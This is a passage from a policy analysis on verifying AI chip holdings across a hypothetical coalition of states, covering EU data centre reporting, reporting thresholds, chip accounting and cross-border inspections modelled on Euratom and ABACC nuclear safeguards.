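The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published in June, would not close the gap. Its main purpose for data centres is to get more built, and the Commission hopes to triple EU capacity in five to seven years. Article 15 would have the Commission monitor the compute available in the Union, the demand for data centre capacity and the difference between the two. But it does not oblige operators to report anything, and it does not specify a unit for measuring compute. Member states would use the existing energy and water indicators when setting sustainability requirements in special zones for new data centres. The proposal's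 penalties apply to a separate chapter on cloud services for public bodies.

OMI, an advocacy group that wants cloud infrastructure treated as a public utility, had asked the Commission to go further and make cloud providers publish the number and type of their chips and how heavily customers use them. It argued that nobody knows how much cloud capacity Europe already has, so governments may pay for more than they need. This economic argument for counting chips might persuade governments that have little interest in inspections. Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal, and a duty to report chips would give the Commission the data it needs for Article 15.

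Change could also come through the database itself. A draft EU rating scheme would require the Commission to review the scheme by the end of 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The review could add partial auditing of what operators report and indicators of equipment performance, though these indicators would not necessarily count chips.

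### Comparing thresholds

Governments have set thresholds in different units, so the thresholds are hard to compare. The table converts four of them to numbers of H100s, counting 15,800 units of total processing performance and 1.25 kilowatts for each chip. The last column shows how long that number of H100s would take to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, again at 40% of 10^15 operations a second per chip.

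| Threshold | H100s | Total processing performance | IT power | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 16 | 0.25 million | 20 kW | 50 years |
| German reporting law | 240 | 3.8 million | 300 kW | 3.3 years |
| EU database | 400 | 6.3 million | 500 kW | 2 years |
| US rule on remote access | 760 | 12 million | 950 kW | 1 year |

The US rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 chips (12 million divided by 15,800). At 40% use, those chips together perform 3.04 × 10^17 operations a second and would take about 33 million seconds, or 381 days, to reach 10^25. Training such a model quickly would require far more chips, so a threshold of 760 would cover nearly any site where someone could do it. The MIRI limit of 16 is low because that makes it hard to assemble a large cluster from unreported holdings, since matching 760 chips would take 48 of them.

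The choice of unit also determines whether a threshold loosens as chips improve. If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, an operator could run the equivalent of nearly 800 H100s on 500 kilowatts. A power threshold therefore allows more computing each time chips become more efficient, even if no one has decided to loosen it. A threshold set in total processing performance stays at the same level of computing power, though it takes fewer chips to reach it. The coalition could use that unit and have its technical body propose a new number each year for members to vote on.

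### Too low or too high

Suppose State A of the invented coalition sets its threshold at 100 chips, measured in H100-equivalents, and declares 100,000 chips at 60 sites. Its six large sites hold 78,000, 14 medium sites hold 14,000 and 40 small sites hold 8,000. Another 240 universities, hospitals and small companies own between 16 and 99 chips each, for a total of 6,000.

Inspectors visit each large site twice a year, at 20 person-days a visit, as in the earlier example. They visit the others once a year, which takes eight person-days at a medium site, four at a small one and two at the smallest. State A's choice of threshold then has these effects:

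| Threshold in chips | Sites | Chips covered | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 | 78,000 | 240 |
| 760 | 20 | 92,000 | 352 |
| 100 | 60 | 100,000 | 512 |
| 16 | 300 | 106,000 | 992 |

Lowering the threshold from 100 to 16 nearly doubles the work and adds 6% to the chips covered. State A alone would then need more than the 800 person-days that the region's four pooled inspectors can provide. In State A, the inspectors would spend almost half their time at universities, hospitals and small companies, leaving less for the six buildings that hold most of the state's chips.

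A high threshold saves that effort but gives operators a reason to split their holdings. With a threshold of 760 chips, a company with 3,000 could put 750 in each of four buildings and report none of them. If a fast network let the four sites train one model together without losing efficiency, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 96 days. The company could also keep the chips in one building and register them to four subsidiaries.

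The EU rules would not stop an operator from avoiding reporting by splitting its computing power across sites. The European Commission requires a separate report for each location, and for each data centre on a shared campus. This helps officials find sites, but the 500-kilowatt threshold also applies to each data centre separately. An operator with four 450-kilowatt centres in different towns could have room for 1,440 H100s without having to report any of the centres. The US rule is the better model because it adds linked data centres together. A coalition should also add together all data centres with the same ultimate owner, whether or not they are linked.

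A shared register would be particularly useful for identifying companies that spread their chips across several states. A company with 700 chips in each of the four states would be below a threshold of 760 in every national register, although it held 2,800 in the region. Only an authority that could see all four registers would know that the company had to report.

The coalition can reduce the conflict between the two risks by using one threshold for reporting and a higher one for routine visits. State A could require declarations from sites with at least 100 chips, inspect every site with more than 760, and visit a random tenth of the 40 small sites each year. That would take 368 person-days, only 16 more than ignoring the small sites. The operators of those sites would know that an inspector might come.

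### Who files the declaration

The EU requires data centre operators to report, which works well when the same company owns the building and the machines. But 54% of the data centres in the first round were colocation centres, where the operator supplies space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. The consultants found that these operators often lack data about their customers' equipment, and that confidentiality clauses may stop them from passing on what they do know. The European Commission lets them collect figures from customers anonymously and estimate some of the missing data.

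That is acceptable for energy statistics but would defeat the purpose of a chip register. A declaration from Speedmatrix's landlord in Malaysia, for instance, might have listed a tenant and a power bill but no chips. The coalition should require the owner of the chips to declare them, wherever the chips are, and the landlord to declare its tenants and how much power each has contracted for. If a tenant declared 500 chips but rented three megawatts, enough for about 2,400 H100s, the coalition could then ask it to explain the difference. Cloud companies would separately report customers that rent more than the threshold.

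The declarations could go through national regulators, as most would prefer, but the EU's experience shows the drawbacks. According to EUDCA, states may add questions, cover more operators or build their own platforms when they write the EU's energy directive into national law. Germany used this freedom to require reports from sites of 300 kilowatts or more. Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data, which weakened the results for the whole Union. One such failure would do more damage in a coalition of four states, especially if it happened in State B, which has half the region's large sites. Operators should therefore file on a common form and send a copy directly to the regional body, so that a slow national office can't delay the regional count.

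### How often

EU operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, so a site that installs chips in January 2027 need not mention them until May 2028, 16 months later. The server figures also cover only the equipment in place on 31 December, so they omit a machine that arrives in January and leaves in November. These gaps hardly matter for a long-term study of energy use, but they do matter for governing computing power, because a large cluster can finish a training run within a month and smugglers can move a server in an afternoon.

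Chip owners could report each purchase, sale or move within two weeks and confirm their total every quarter. Prompt reports would let the regional body compare members' shipping records soon after the chips change hands or move. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act contains a similar duty for a different purpose. It would require cloud providers approved for public contracts to report any material change as soon as possible.

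The extra paperwork would be modest. In a survey for the EU study, with nine usable answers, about 40% of operators took less than two hours to report and a similar share took more than eight. At eight hours each, quarterly statements from State A's 60 sites would take 1,920 hours a year, or about one full-time job across the industry. Operators may find the format more annoying than the frequency. At a workshop for the same study, 75% of participants rated the EU scheme difficult or fairly difficult, and operators asked for clearer definitions and a way to upload data automatically. Most owners already track their chips in inventory software, so the coalition should accept files exported from it.

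### Military sites and trade secrets

Governments will insist on an exemption for their armed forces. Linklaters reports that the EU's draft rating scheme exempts data centres supporting defence and civil protection. An exemption that broad would be risky for chips, because a commercial operator might claim it after signing one contract with a defence ministry.

The coalition could exempt a military site's location, equipment and customers from the declaration but still require the government to report the total number of exempt chips. Suppose sellers' records show that 105,000 chips went to State A, which has declared 100,000. If State A may keep its military total secret, inspectors cannot tell 5,000 military chips from 5,000 that someone smuggled out. If it reports 5,000 military chips, the figures match. The government could still lie, but an official would have to sign the false number.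 Where soldiers and companies share a building, the operator would declare the commercial part as usual.

Trade secrets affect many more sites. The European Commission deals with them by limiting who can see the data. The Commission sees every report, each member state sees only the reports from its own territory, and the public sees totals and averages. Averages by size or type of data centre appear only where at least three centres have reported, but the regulation sets no such minimum for national totals. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting data centre in the first round, so publishing any of these countries' total power use would reveal that operator's figure. State D, with its single large site, would have the same problem.

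Legal promises of confidentiality have not fully reassured the industry. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises and certifies data centres, noted that the Commission had restated in an email that February that the database was confidential. But Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting. It adds that the Netherlands has since published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent problems with quality. Publication therefore lets outsiders find mistakes that officials miss. Publishing data on chips is riskier, because a list of sites and their contents would help thieves and hostile governments as well as researchers.

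A coalition could copy the EU's arrangement but have the regional body compare two states' records and tell both governments only when the records disagree. If each state saw only its own declarations, State A couldn't trace its 2,000 missing chips into State B. With the comparison, State A would learn that a shipment was missing, but not how many chips State B's other companies own.

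## Checking declarations against other records

An operator that hides 2,000 chips will leave them out of its declaration, so the regional body needs records the operator does not write. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside checks. Chip sellers, customs offices and power companies already hold much of the necessary information, and officials can compare it with the declaration before anyone visits a site.

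Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are increasingly able to train one model across several sites. The natural first check is therefore to work out how many chips a state should have.

### The balance for State A

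The regional body adds up the chips that entered a state, subtracts those that left or wore out, and compares the result with the declarations. Nuclear inspectors do much the same with uranium and plutonium. For the invented State A, the account looks like this:

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped in by suppliers | 112,000 |
| Lawfully exported | −3,000 |
| Retired | −2,000 |
| Should remain | 107,000 |
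| Declared | 100,000 |
| Unexplained gap | 7,000 |

These are H100-equivalents, and they leave out the 6,000 chips that small owners hold below the reporting threshold.

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so the missing chips would draw about 10 megawatts. Running together, they could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 41 days. For comparison, Singapore charged an executive in November 2026 over questionable purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight AI chips, the case would involve about 7,300 chips.

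The gap is nevertheless small compared with the totals behind it. If suppliers overstated their deliveries by about 6%, that alone would produce it.

### Sellers' records and serial numbers

Chip sales records already exist, and the main obstacle is getting sellers to share them. The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would collect the previous few years of records from chipmakers and distributors. The draft's rationale is that even a classified government programme probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

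But a chipmaker may not know who ended up with its chips. Nvidia sells most of its data centre GPUs through intermediaries, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but Bloomberg found the count 50,000 short, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia also says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet in November of that year the company still imported 17,544 or more GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, according to trade records from Malaysia. A regional body should therefore collect sales records from distributors and server makers too.

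Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. He also considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, so the oldest deliveries are likely to be the hardest part of State A's 112,000 to verify.

Serial numbers can connect a particular machine to its first buyer, which a count cannot do. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used them to trace servers reportedly in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The evidence included Chinese loan filings that listed a rack of GB300 chips in Shanghai as security for $14 million, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

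*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking who owns randomly sampled chips and where they are, from manufacture to destruction. If declarations included serial numbers, a coalition could do this for new chips without waiting for new technology. Older chips would take longer, because someone would first have to find them.

### Power, satellites and suppliers' documents

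Electricity use might show where the missing chips are, which a balance cannot do. Data centres draw power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. State A's grid operator could list every steady load above one megawatt and strike off the declared data centres and known factories, leaving officials with a shortlist of addresses.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but finds no published study of its false alarm rate. That rate could be high, because Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts continuously, and that a 1,000-chip site uses about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. An operator could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Still, the MIRI draft notes that electricity data are generally less sensitive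 than other intelligence, so members might share them more readily.

Satellites can observe a state without its permission and detect large data centres by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site can fit in 2,000 square metres, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. State A's missing chips would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect if they were all in one building. If they were split among seven, each building would need only the sort of air-cooled equipment found on hotels and supermarkets.

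A series of satellite images may also be more useful than a single image taken after a gap appears. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites are probably good at tracking the construction of an underwater data centre, but that finding a completed one would be much harder.

Auditors can also check declarations against suppliers' documents and company accounts, and they can begin now. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and the firms that sell them keep delivery papers. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, 7,000 chips cost $210 million, which is hard to keep out of a company's accounts. However, an operator can forge documents. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits, suppliers' documents and satellite images as supplements because a determined state could get around each of them.

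### Staff and the chips themselves

Technicians at an undeclared site know it exists but may not know that nobody declared it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has reported, and arranging regular meetings between staff and inspectors. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would encourage people to come forward.

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their results are uncertain and depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Building a large AI model involves hundreds of people, but a few well-vetted technicians might be enough to keep a secret site of 7,000 chips running. National intelligence agencies may hear of such a site first. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these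 agencies, so the regional body will need a way to receive tips from its members.

A chip's response times could also help prove its location. In the system Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies, which limits how far away it can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could not be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away.

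Checking a chip's location by its response time would work better for detecting chips that leave the region than for deciding which of two neighbours has them. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, are close enough for their response times to overlap. The method is also the least ready of those discussed here. It needs new chips or an added processor, and probably better protection against tampering, because each chip signs its answers with a secret key and anyone who extracted that key could answer from somewhere else.

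### Innocent explanations

Before it starts looking for a hidden building, the regional body should ask State A about ordinary causes of the gap. Each has a question that documents can answer:

| Possible explanation | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Stock in transit | Which shipping papers cover the chips, and when did they arrive or when will they? |
| Double counting | Do the same serial numbers appear in both the chipmaker's and the server maker's reports? |
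| Late reports | Did the chips arrive within the last two weeks, before their owners had to report them? |
| Different units | Did one side count physical chips and the other H100-equivalents? |
| Repairs and replacements | Did a faulty chip go back to the maker for each replacement that came in? |
| Military chips | Has the government reported the total number of exempt chips? |

A difference in units can easily produce a large gap. Suppose an operator buys 2,000 newer chips, each doing the work of 2.5 H100s. If the supplier reports 5,000 H100-equivalents and the operator declares 2,000 chips, the balance will be off by 3,000 even though both reports are accurate. Replacements can also be mistaken for new stock. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia says the US government has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, so some later shipments may not have added to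 Megaspeed's stock.

State A should support its answers with documents. "In transit" is a good explanation for chips on a ship with a known arrival date, but it becomes less convincing if the same chips are still in transit three months later.

### Matching two states' records

State A's customs office recorded 2,000 of the 3,000 chips that left lawfully as going to State B. The regional body can check State B's records for the same shipment.

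If State B's customs office recorded the arrival but no owner declared the chips, the importer is the next party to question. If State B has no record of them, someone may have smuggled them in or sent them elsewhere on the way. They may also never have left State A, in which case State A's gap is really 9,000. The comparison therefore checks State A's balance as well as State B's.

Analysts already do a rough version of this with public data. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) takes its figure from Taiwanese government statistics, by way of a social media post, which shows how an exporting country's records can reveal what another country imported. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia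 to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or enough to buy about nine H100s. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

Customs officials could check declarations much better using individual customs entries, but confidentiality laws often restrict what they may share with another government. The coalition's treaty would need to let them send the regional body a few details, such as the serial numbers, quantity, date, sender and receiver. Prices and information about unrelated goods could stay confidential.

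A more basic problem is that product codes may not identify AI servers. Customs offices classify goods by an international system whose first six digits are common to its users, and states can add digits for more detail. Tom's Hardware, writing about a surge in Taiwanese shipments to Malaysia, notes that these codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. A shipment might also leave one state as "servers" and enter the next as "computer parts". Members could agree on a separate code for AI servers and require the chip model and number on every entry. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and these changes would also help with that.

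Chips that leave State A on 30 December may enter State B in January, so the two states' annual totals will differ even if nobody has done anything wrong. Officials should match individual shipments and allow, say, 30 days for each to arrive. They also need the data promptly. C4ADS published its analysis of shipments from 2023 to 2025 in September 2026, by which time a buyer could have finished many training runs.

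### Finding the owner

Even when a declared shipment matches other records, little may be known about the company that received it. Nvidia says that Megaspeed is fully owned outside China and has no Chinese shareholders, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Both could be right, because a list of shareholders need not include everyone who controls them.

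To trace ownership, officials take the operator's shareholder register, look up each company on it, and repeat until they reach named people, a government or a company with widely held shares. They should trace control as well as percentages. If one family owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of an operator, its economic share of the operator is only 36% (60% × 60%), but it can outvote everyone else at both levels. A rule based only on economic shares above 50% would miss this control.

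The four members could connect their company registers fairly cheaply, but the registers will often show only a holding company registered outside the coalition. The coalition should therefore make each chip owner name the people who ultimately control it and provide evidence. If an owner refused, the regional body could mark the owner's declaration as incomplete and check that owner's chips first.

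### When a query becomes an inspection

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly serious responses to ambiguous evidence. A verifier can first ask for clarification, then investigate a particular organisation or site, then request more intrusive access than usual. In extreme cases it could demand a pause in computing or impose a partial penalty. They cite arms control, where permanent consultative commissions helped parties settle doubts early.

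A coalition should decide in advance how large a gap leads to each step. Otherwise, every query will look like a political accusation and members will argue about whether to send it. To choose the numbers, the regional body needs to know how large honest errors usually are. Suppose that errors in State A's quarterly balance average out to zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,500 chips. Suppose also that an operator might hide 4,000. The choice of trigger then has these effects:

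| Gap that triggers an inspection | Chance of inspecting an honest state | Chance of missing 4,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 16% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 25% |
| 4,500 | 0.1% | 63% |

With four balances a year, the lowest trigger would cause a needless inspection about twice every three years, and the middle one about once in 11 years. The highest would almost never cause one, but it would miss the hidden chips more than half the time.

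The coalition could use two limits to reduce both errors. Any gap above 1,500 chips would automatically lead to a written query, and State A would have 30 days to answer with documents. If more than 3,000 chips remained unexplained, the regional body would request an inspection. If between 1,500 and 3,000 remained unexplained, it would request one only if another source, such as a power record, pointed to a particular site. Smaller members would need lower limits, based on their own past errors.

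State A's gap of 7,000 chips is too large to be chance under these assumptions, although a repeated mistake such as double counting could still explain it. If the state's documents accounted for 4,500 of the chips, 2,500 would remain, and inspectors would need a second piece of evidence to justify an inspection. If the documents accounted for only 2,000, the remaining 5,000 would be enough to justify one. Inspectors could start with the importers whose declarations didn't match their deliveries, and use power and ownership records to choose among their buildings. A specific and credible tip about a hidden site should be enough for a visit, however many chips remain unexplained.

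The regional body should also carry forward any gap between an operator's declarations and other records. If it reset the gap to zero each quarter, an operator could remove 1,000 chips four times a year without ever prompting a query.

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to settle a discrepancy from documents. Bloomberg figures relayed by Crypto News Navigator show that it had imported 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell line made up more than half of its hardware imports. Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia also told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal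 transfers to China, according to Thairath Online. A year later the matter was still open, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice was leading the inquiry.

Records can agree even when hardware has been diverted. Gigabyte says it shipped its racks to Malaysia under an export licence, so the seller's and importer's papers could have matched. If the racks then left without an export entry, the balance would still count them as being in Malaysia, and so might the owner's declaration. Only a physical inspection would show that they were missing.

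Renting chips to a forbidden customer leaves none missing, because the chips never move. Cloud companies' billing records are the best check on such rentals, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as usable now. But each company has records only of its own customers, so the regional body would have to combine them to find a forbidden customer that had spread its work among several providers.

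## Inspecting data centres across borders

Once a gap in the records or a credible tip justifies a visit, inspectors have to enter the building and count the chips. If State B's regulator does this alone, the other members have to trust its count. But State B may worry about what else a neighbour's officials would see if they did the inspection.

Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civil uranium and plutonium out of weapons, offer two existing models for inspecting data centres across borders. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, who can enter civil nuclear plants in any member state. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, borrows specialists from both countries and sends each country's specialists to inspect the other's plants.

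### Euratom's permanent inspectors

Six European states founded Euratom by treaty in 1957, and the European Commission runs its inspections. Under the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission must ensure that users do not divert nuclear material from its declared purpose. Operators must describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of their material.

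The Commission recruits the inspectors. It consults a member state before an inspector's first assignment there, but need not do so before that inspector's later ones. Inspectors who show their credentials have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. Officials of the host state may accompany them but may not delay them. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

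Three days would be too long to wait at a data centre, because staff could remove hundreds of servers in that time. A coalition governing compute should normally respond to a refused inspection with an emergency order.

The Euratom Treaty exempts material that a state is processing for defence or keeping at a military site. In 2006 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy at all (European Commission, 2007). A coalition that exempts military chips would limit its inspectors in the same way.

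In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, all permanent EU officials. They monitored about 700 installations and some 1,500 small holders of nuclear material, and carried out 1,167 on-site inspections, almost a tenth of them unannounced.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects many of the same plants, and at first the two organisations duplicated much of each other's work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA took more than 300 samples for laboratory analysis in Euratom countries in 1990. Euratom probably took at least as many, although half the total would have been enough. In 1992 they agreed on the principle of "one job, one person" and decided to share equipment and laboratories, but each would still reach its own conclusions. At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's work fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Across all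 the Euratom states where the IAEA applied these safeguards, its work fell from about 3,000 person-days to 1,200, partly because two large plants had closed.

A coalition could use the same principle to avoid doing every inspection twice. One inspector could read the serial numbers in a data centre, and a colleague from another state could recheck a random tenth of them. That would add about 10% to the work of reading them, whereas a second full reading would double it.

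### Euratom's penalties

Article 83 of the treaty gives the Commission four ways to penalise a company, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. A warning.
2. The loss of any special benefits, for example funding or technical help.
3. Outside administration for up to four months, under people whom the Commission and the host state choose together.
4. The withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

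The list does not include fines. The fourth sanction could still shut a company down, since a fuel plant cannot operate without uranium. The equivalent for a data centre would be removing its chips.

The Commission has rarely used these powers. The case numbers suggest that its first decision came in 1990, 33 years after the treaty. It concerned Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which ran a fuel plant in Lingen, Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), on 8 May staff left a pallet of containers near the store for empty ones and forgot about it. The containers still held about 147 kilograms of uranium oxide containing enriched uranium. Three days later another employee assumed that they were empty, changed their labels and sent them to the company's American parent, by lorry to Luxembourg and then by air to Seattle. The American plant found the uranium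 on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The Lingen plant, which had not noticed that it was missing, told the Commission the next day.

The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. The plant's annual stocktake differed from its books by only about 0.1%. But the Commission considered a warning too mild, because the plant had exported a significant quantity of enriched uranium without notice and had no back-up checks. It put the company under administration for four months, but only for safeguards matters. The administrators corrected the plant's internal rules, and during that time they could see every document and instruct staff.

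The company appealed on 6 October, about six weeks after the administration began. Under the treaty, an appeal suspends the sanction unless the court orders otherwise. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) enforced the sanction at once, but it came on 7 December, two weeks before the four-month administration ended. By then the company had said it did not oppose the administration. The court's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993), on whether a sanction requires an ongoing breach and whether this one was proportionate, came two years after the administrators had finished. A less cooperative company could have used the appeal to block most of the administration. A coalition should therefore keep measures that protect evidence, such as seals on suspect servers, in force during an appeal.

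Two later cases ended in warnings. At Dounreay in Scotland, Euratom inspectors pointed out unrecorded transfers of uranium after a stocktake in March 1991, and again that August. The operator found a large discrepancy in its November stocktake, so it stopped the plant and counted again. The second count reduced the discrepancy to a size that measurement error could explain. The European Commission gave only a warning in its *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992), partly because the plant was no longer running. It also required one report before the plant restarted and another a month afterwards.

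The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) warned the operator of Sellafield, in England, about its accounting for nuclear material but did not find that any was missing. The company had four months to correct the problems and six more to prove the changes worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*. The Commission repealed the warning in August 2009, as the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010) records.

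All three cases concerned poor bookkeeping or carelessness, so they show little about how well the sanctions would work against a company that was hiding something. If a member state is at fault, the Commission can order it to correct the breach by a deadline and take it to court if it doesn't.

A new safeguards regulation came into force on 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), it reduces the burden on small holders, expands electronic reporting and requires developers of certain complex installations to plan for inspections from the design stage. The penalties remain in the treaty. A coalition could also have new data centres designed with inspections in mind, by asking for machine-readable serial numbers on every rack and a single loading entrance that a camera can cover.

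### ABACC's mutual inspections

Argentina and Brazil were rivals in the 1970s, and both developed nuclear programmes partly outside international safeguards. Outsiders suggested inspections long before the two countries agreed to them. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the agency's origins, describes West Germany's 1974 proposal for a regional inspectorate modelled on Euratom. West Germany was planning to sell Brazil eight reactors and wanted to ease foreign worries about the deal. Three years later a US congressman, Paul Findley, proposed that the two countries inspect each other. Brazil was not interested in either plan.

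Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved after they settled a dispute over dams in 1979 and later returned to civilian rule. In 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited enrichment plants that each country had developed in secret. Technical experts then spent about a year drafting a common accounting system for nuclear material. They first expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but negotiators realised that any irregularity could then become a dispute between the two governments. In 1991 the countries created a separate agency to act as a buffer between them.

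That history is a reason for some caution about a coalition designed mainly to satisfy the US government. West Germany, like the US today, was a supplier that wanted assurances about what it sold. The inspections began only when the two buyers had their own reasons to want them.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Brazil and Argentina, has about 50 inspectors from each country, according to a letter from the two countries' UN ambassadors (Tropepi and Danese, 2025, *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*). Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Dunlap (2022) explains in *ABACC to the future* that the inspectors keep their regular jobs in the nuclear industry and work for the agency only during missions. They therefore know the equipment well. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse samples from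 Brazil.

Brazil and Argentina split ABACC's costs equally, which total about $5 million a year. In 2020 the agency carried out 114 inspections, using 889 inspector-days, or about nine days per inspector. Dividing the whole budget by those days gives about $5,600 a day. At that rate, the 800 person-days the hypothetical coalition needs would cost about $4.5 million a year, the price of 150 H100s at $30,000 each.

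ABACC and the two governments also have an agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1994. It requires the IAEA to take its own measurements while using ABACC's accounting system (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). IAEA inspectors at first doubted that the newly created ABACC could do technical work, and it took three years to persuade them. The two organisations now share equipment and carry out most inspections together.

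Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, complains that the IAEA has never seriously worked out how to use regional findings. By his figures, states covered by Euratom or ABACC account for about 37% of the IAEA's safeguards costs, even though both bodies have their own inspectors. Marzo is ABACC's secretary, so he has an interest in a larger role for it. Still, a compute coalition would be wise to agree with the exporting government in advance on how much the coalition's inspection reports will count in licensing decisions.

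### What ABACC can do about a breach

ABACC can investigate a breach and report it, but it has no equivalent of Article 83. Two of its directors told Dunlap that it is not a nuclear police force. If its specialists find an irregularity, they inform the secretariat and propose what to do. A commission with two members from each country then brings the matter to both governments. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, ABACC can also carry out special inspections when ordinary ones have not provided enough information. ABACC sends its assessment of each inspection to the national authority, which has to deal with the company.

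The IAEA can apply more pressure, since its board can call on ABACC or either country to take urgent action. If the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, the board can report the state after giving it every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. NTI says a case of non-compliance would go to the UN Security Council.

A compute coalition that copied ABACC would have no such organisation to turn to. It would need its own penalties, or an agreement that the exporting government would withhold chips after a serious finding. It could settle accusations more easily than ABACC, whose commission might divide evenly if one country accused the other. In a coalition of four, three states could outvote the accused member.

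### Choosing the coalition's inspectors

The two organisations use their people very differently. The table gives Euratom's figures for 2016 and those that ABACC publishes for 2025.

| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | More than 130 permanent officials | 98 specialists lent by two countries |
| Facilities | About 700, plus 1,500 small holders | 75 |
| Inspections a year | 1,167 | 119 |
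| Inspections for each inspector | About 9 | About 1.2 |
| Penalties on companies | Four, from a warning to loss of material | None |

Four to eight permanent inspectors could provide the 800 person-days a year that the hypothetical coalition needs. If each inspector served only nine days a year, as ABACC's do, the coalition would need about 90. It might struggle to find that many people who know AI servers and whose employers would release them. Training is less of an obstacle, since ABACC's introductory course for ten new Argentine inspectors in October 2026 took five days.

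Mutual inspection is also harder to arrange among four states than between two. Suppose each state supplies inspectors in proportion to its number of large sites, and none may inspect its own. State B has ten of the 20 sites, so it supplies 400 of the 800 person-days, which is exactly what the sites in A, C and D need. Those three states supply the other 400 to State B. This covers every site with no inspectors to spare, but State A's inspectors would never visit State C. The other three states would have to supply more than their share if State B built an 11th site, or if every team needed inspectors from two states.

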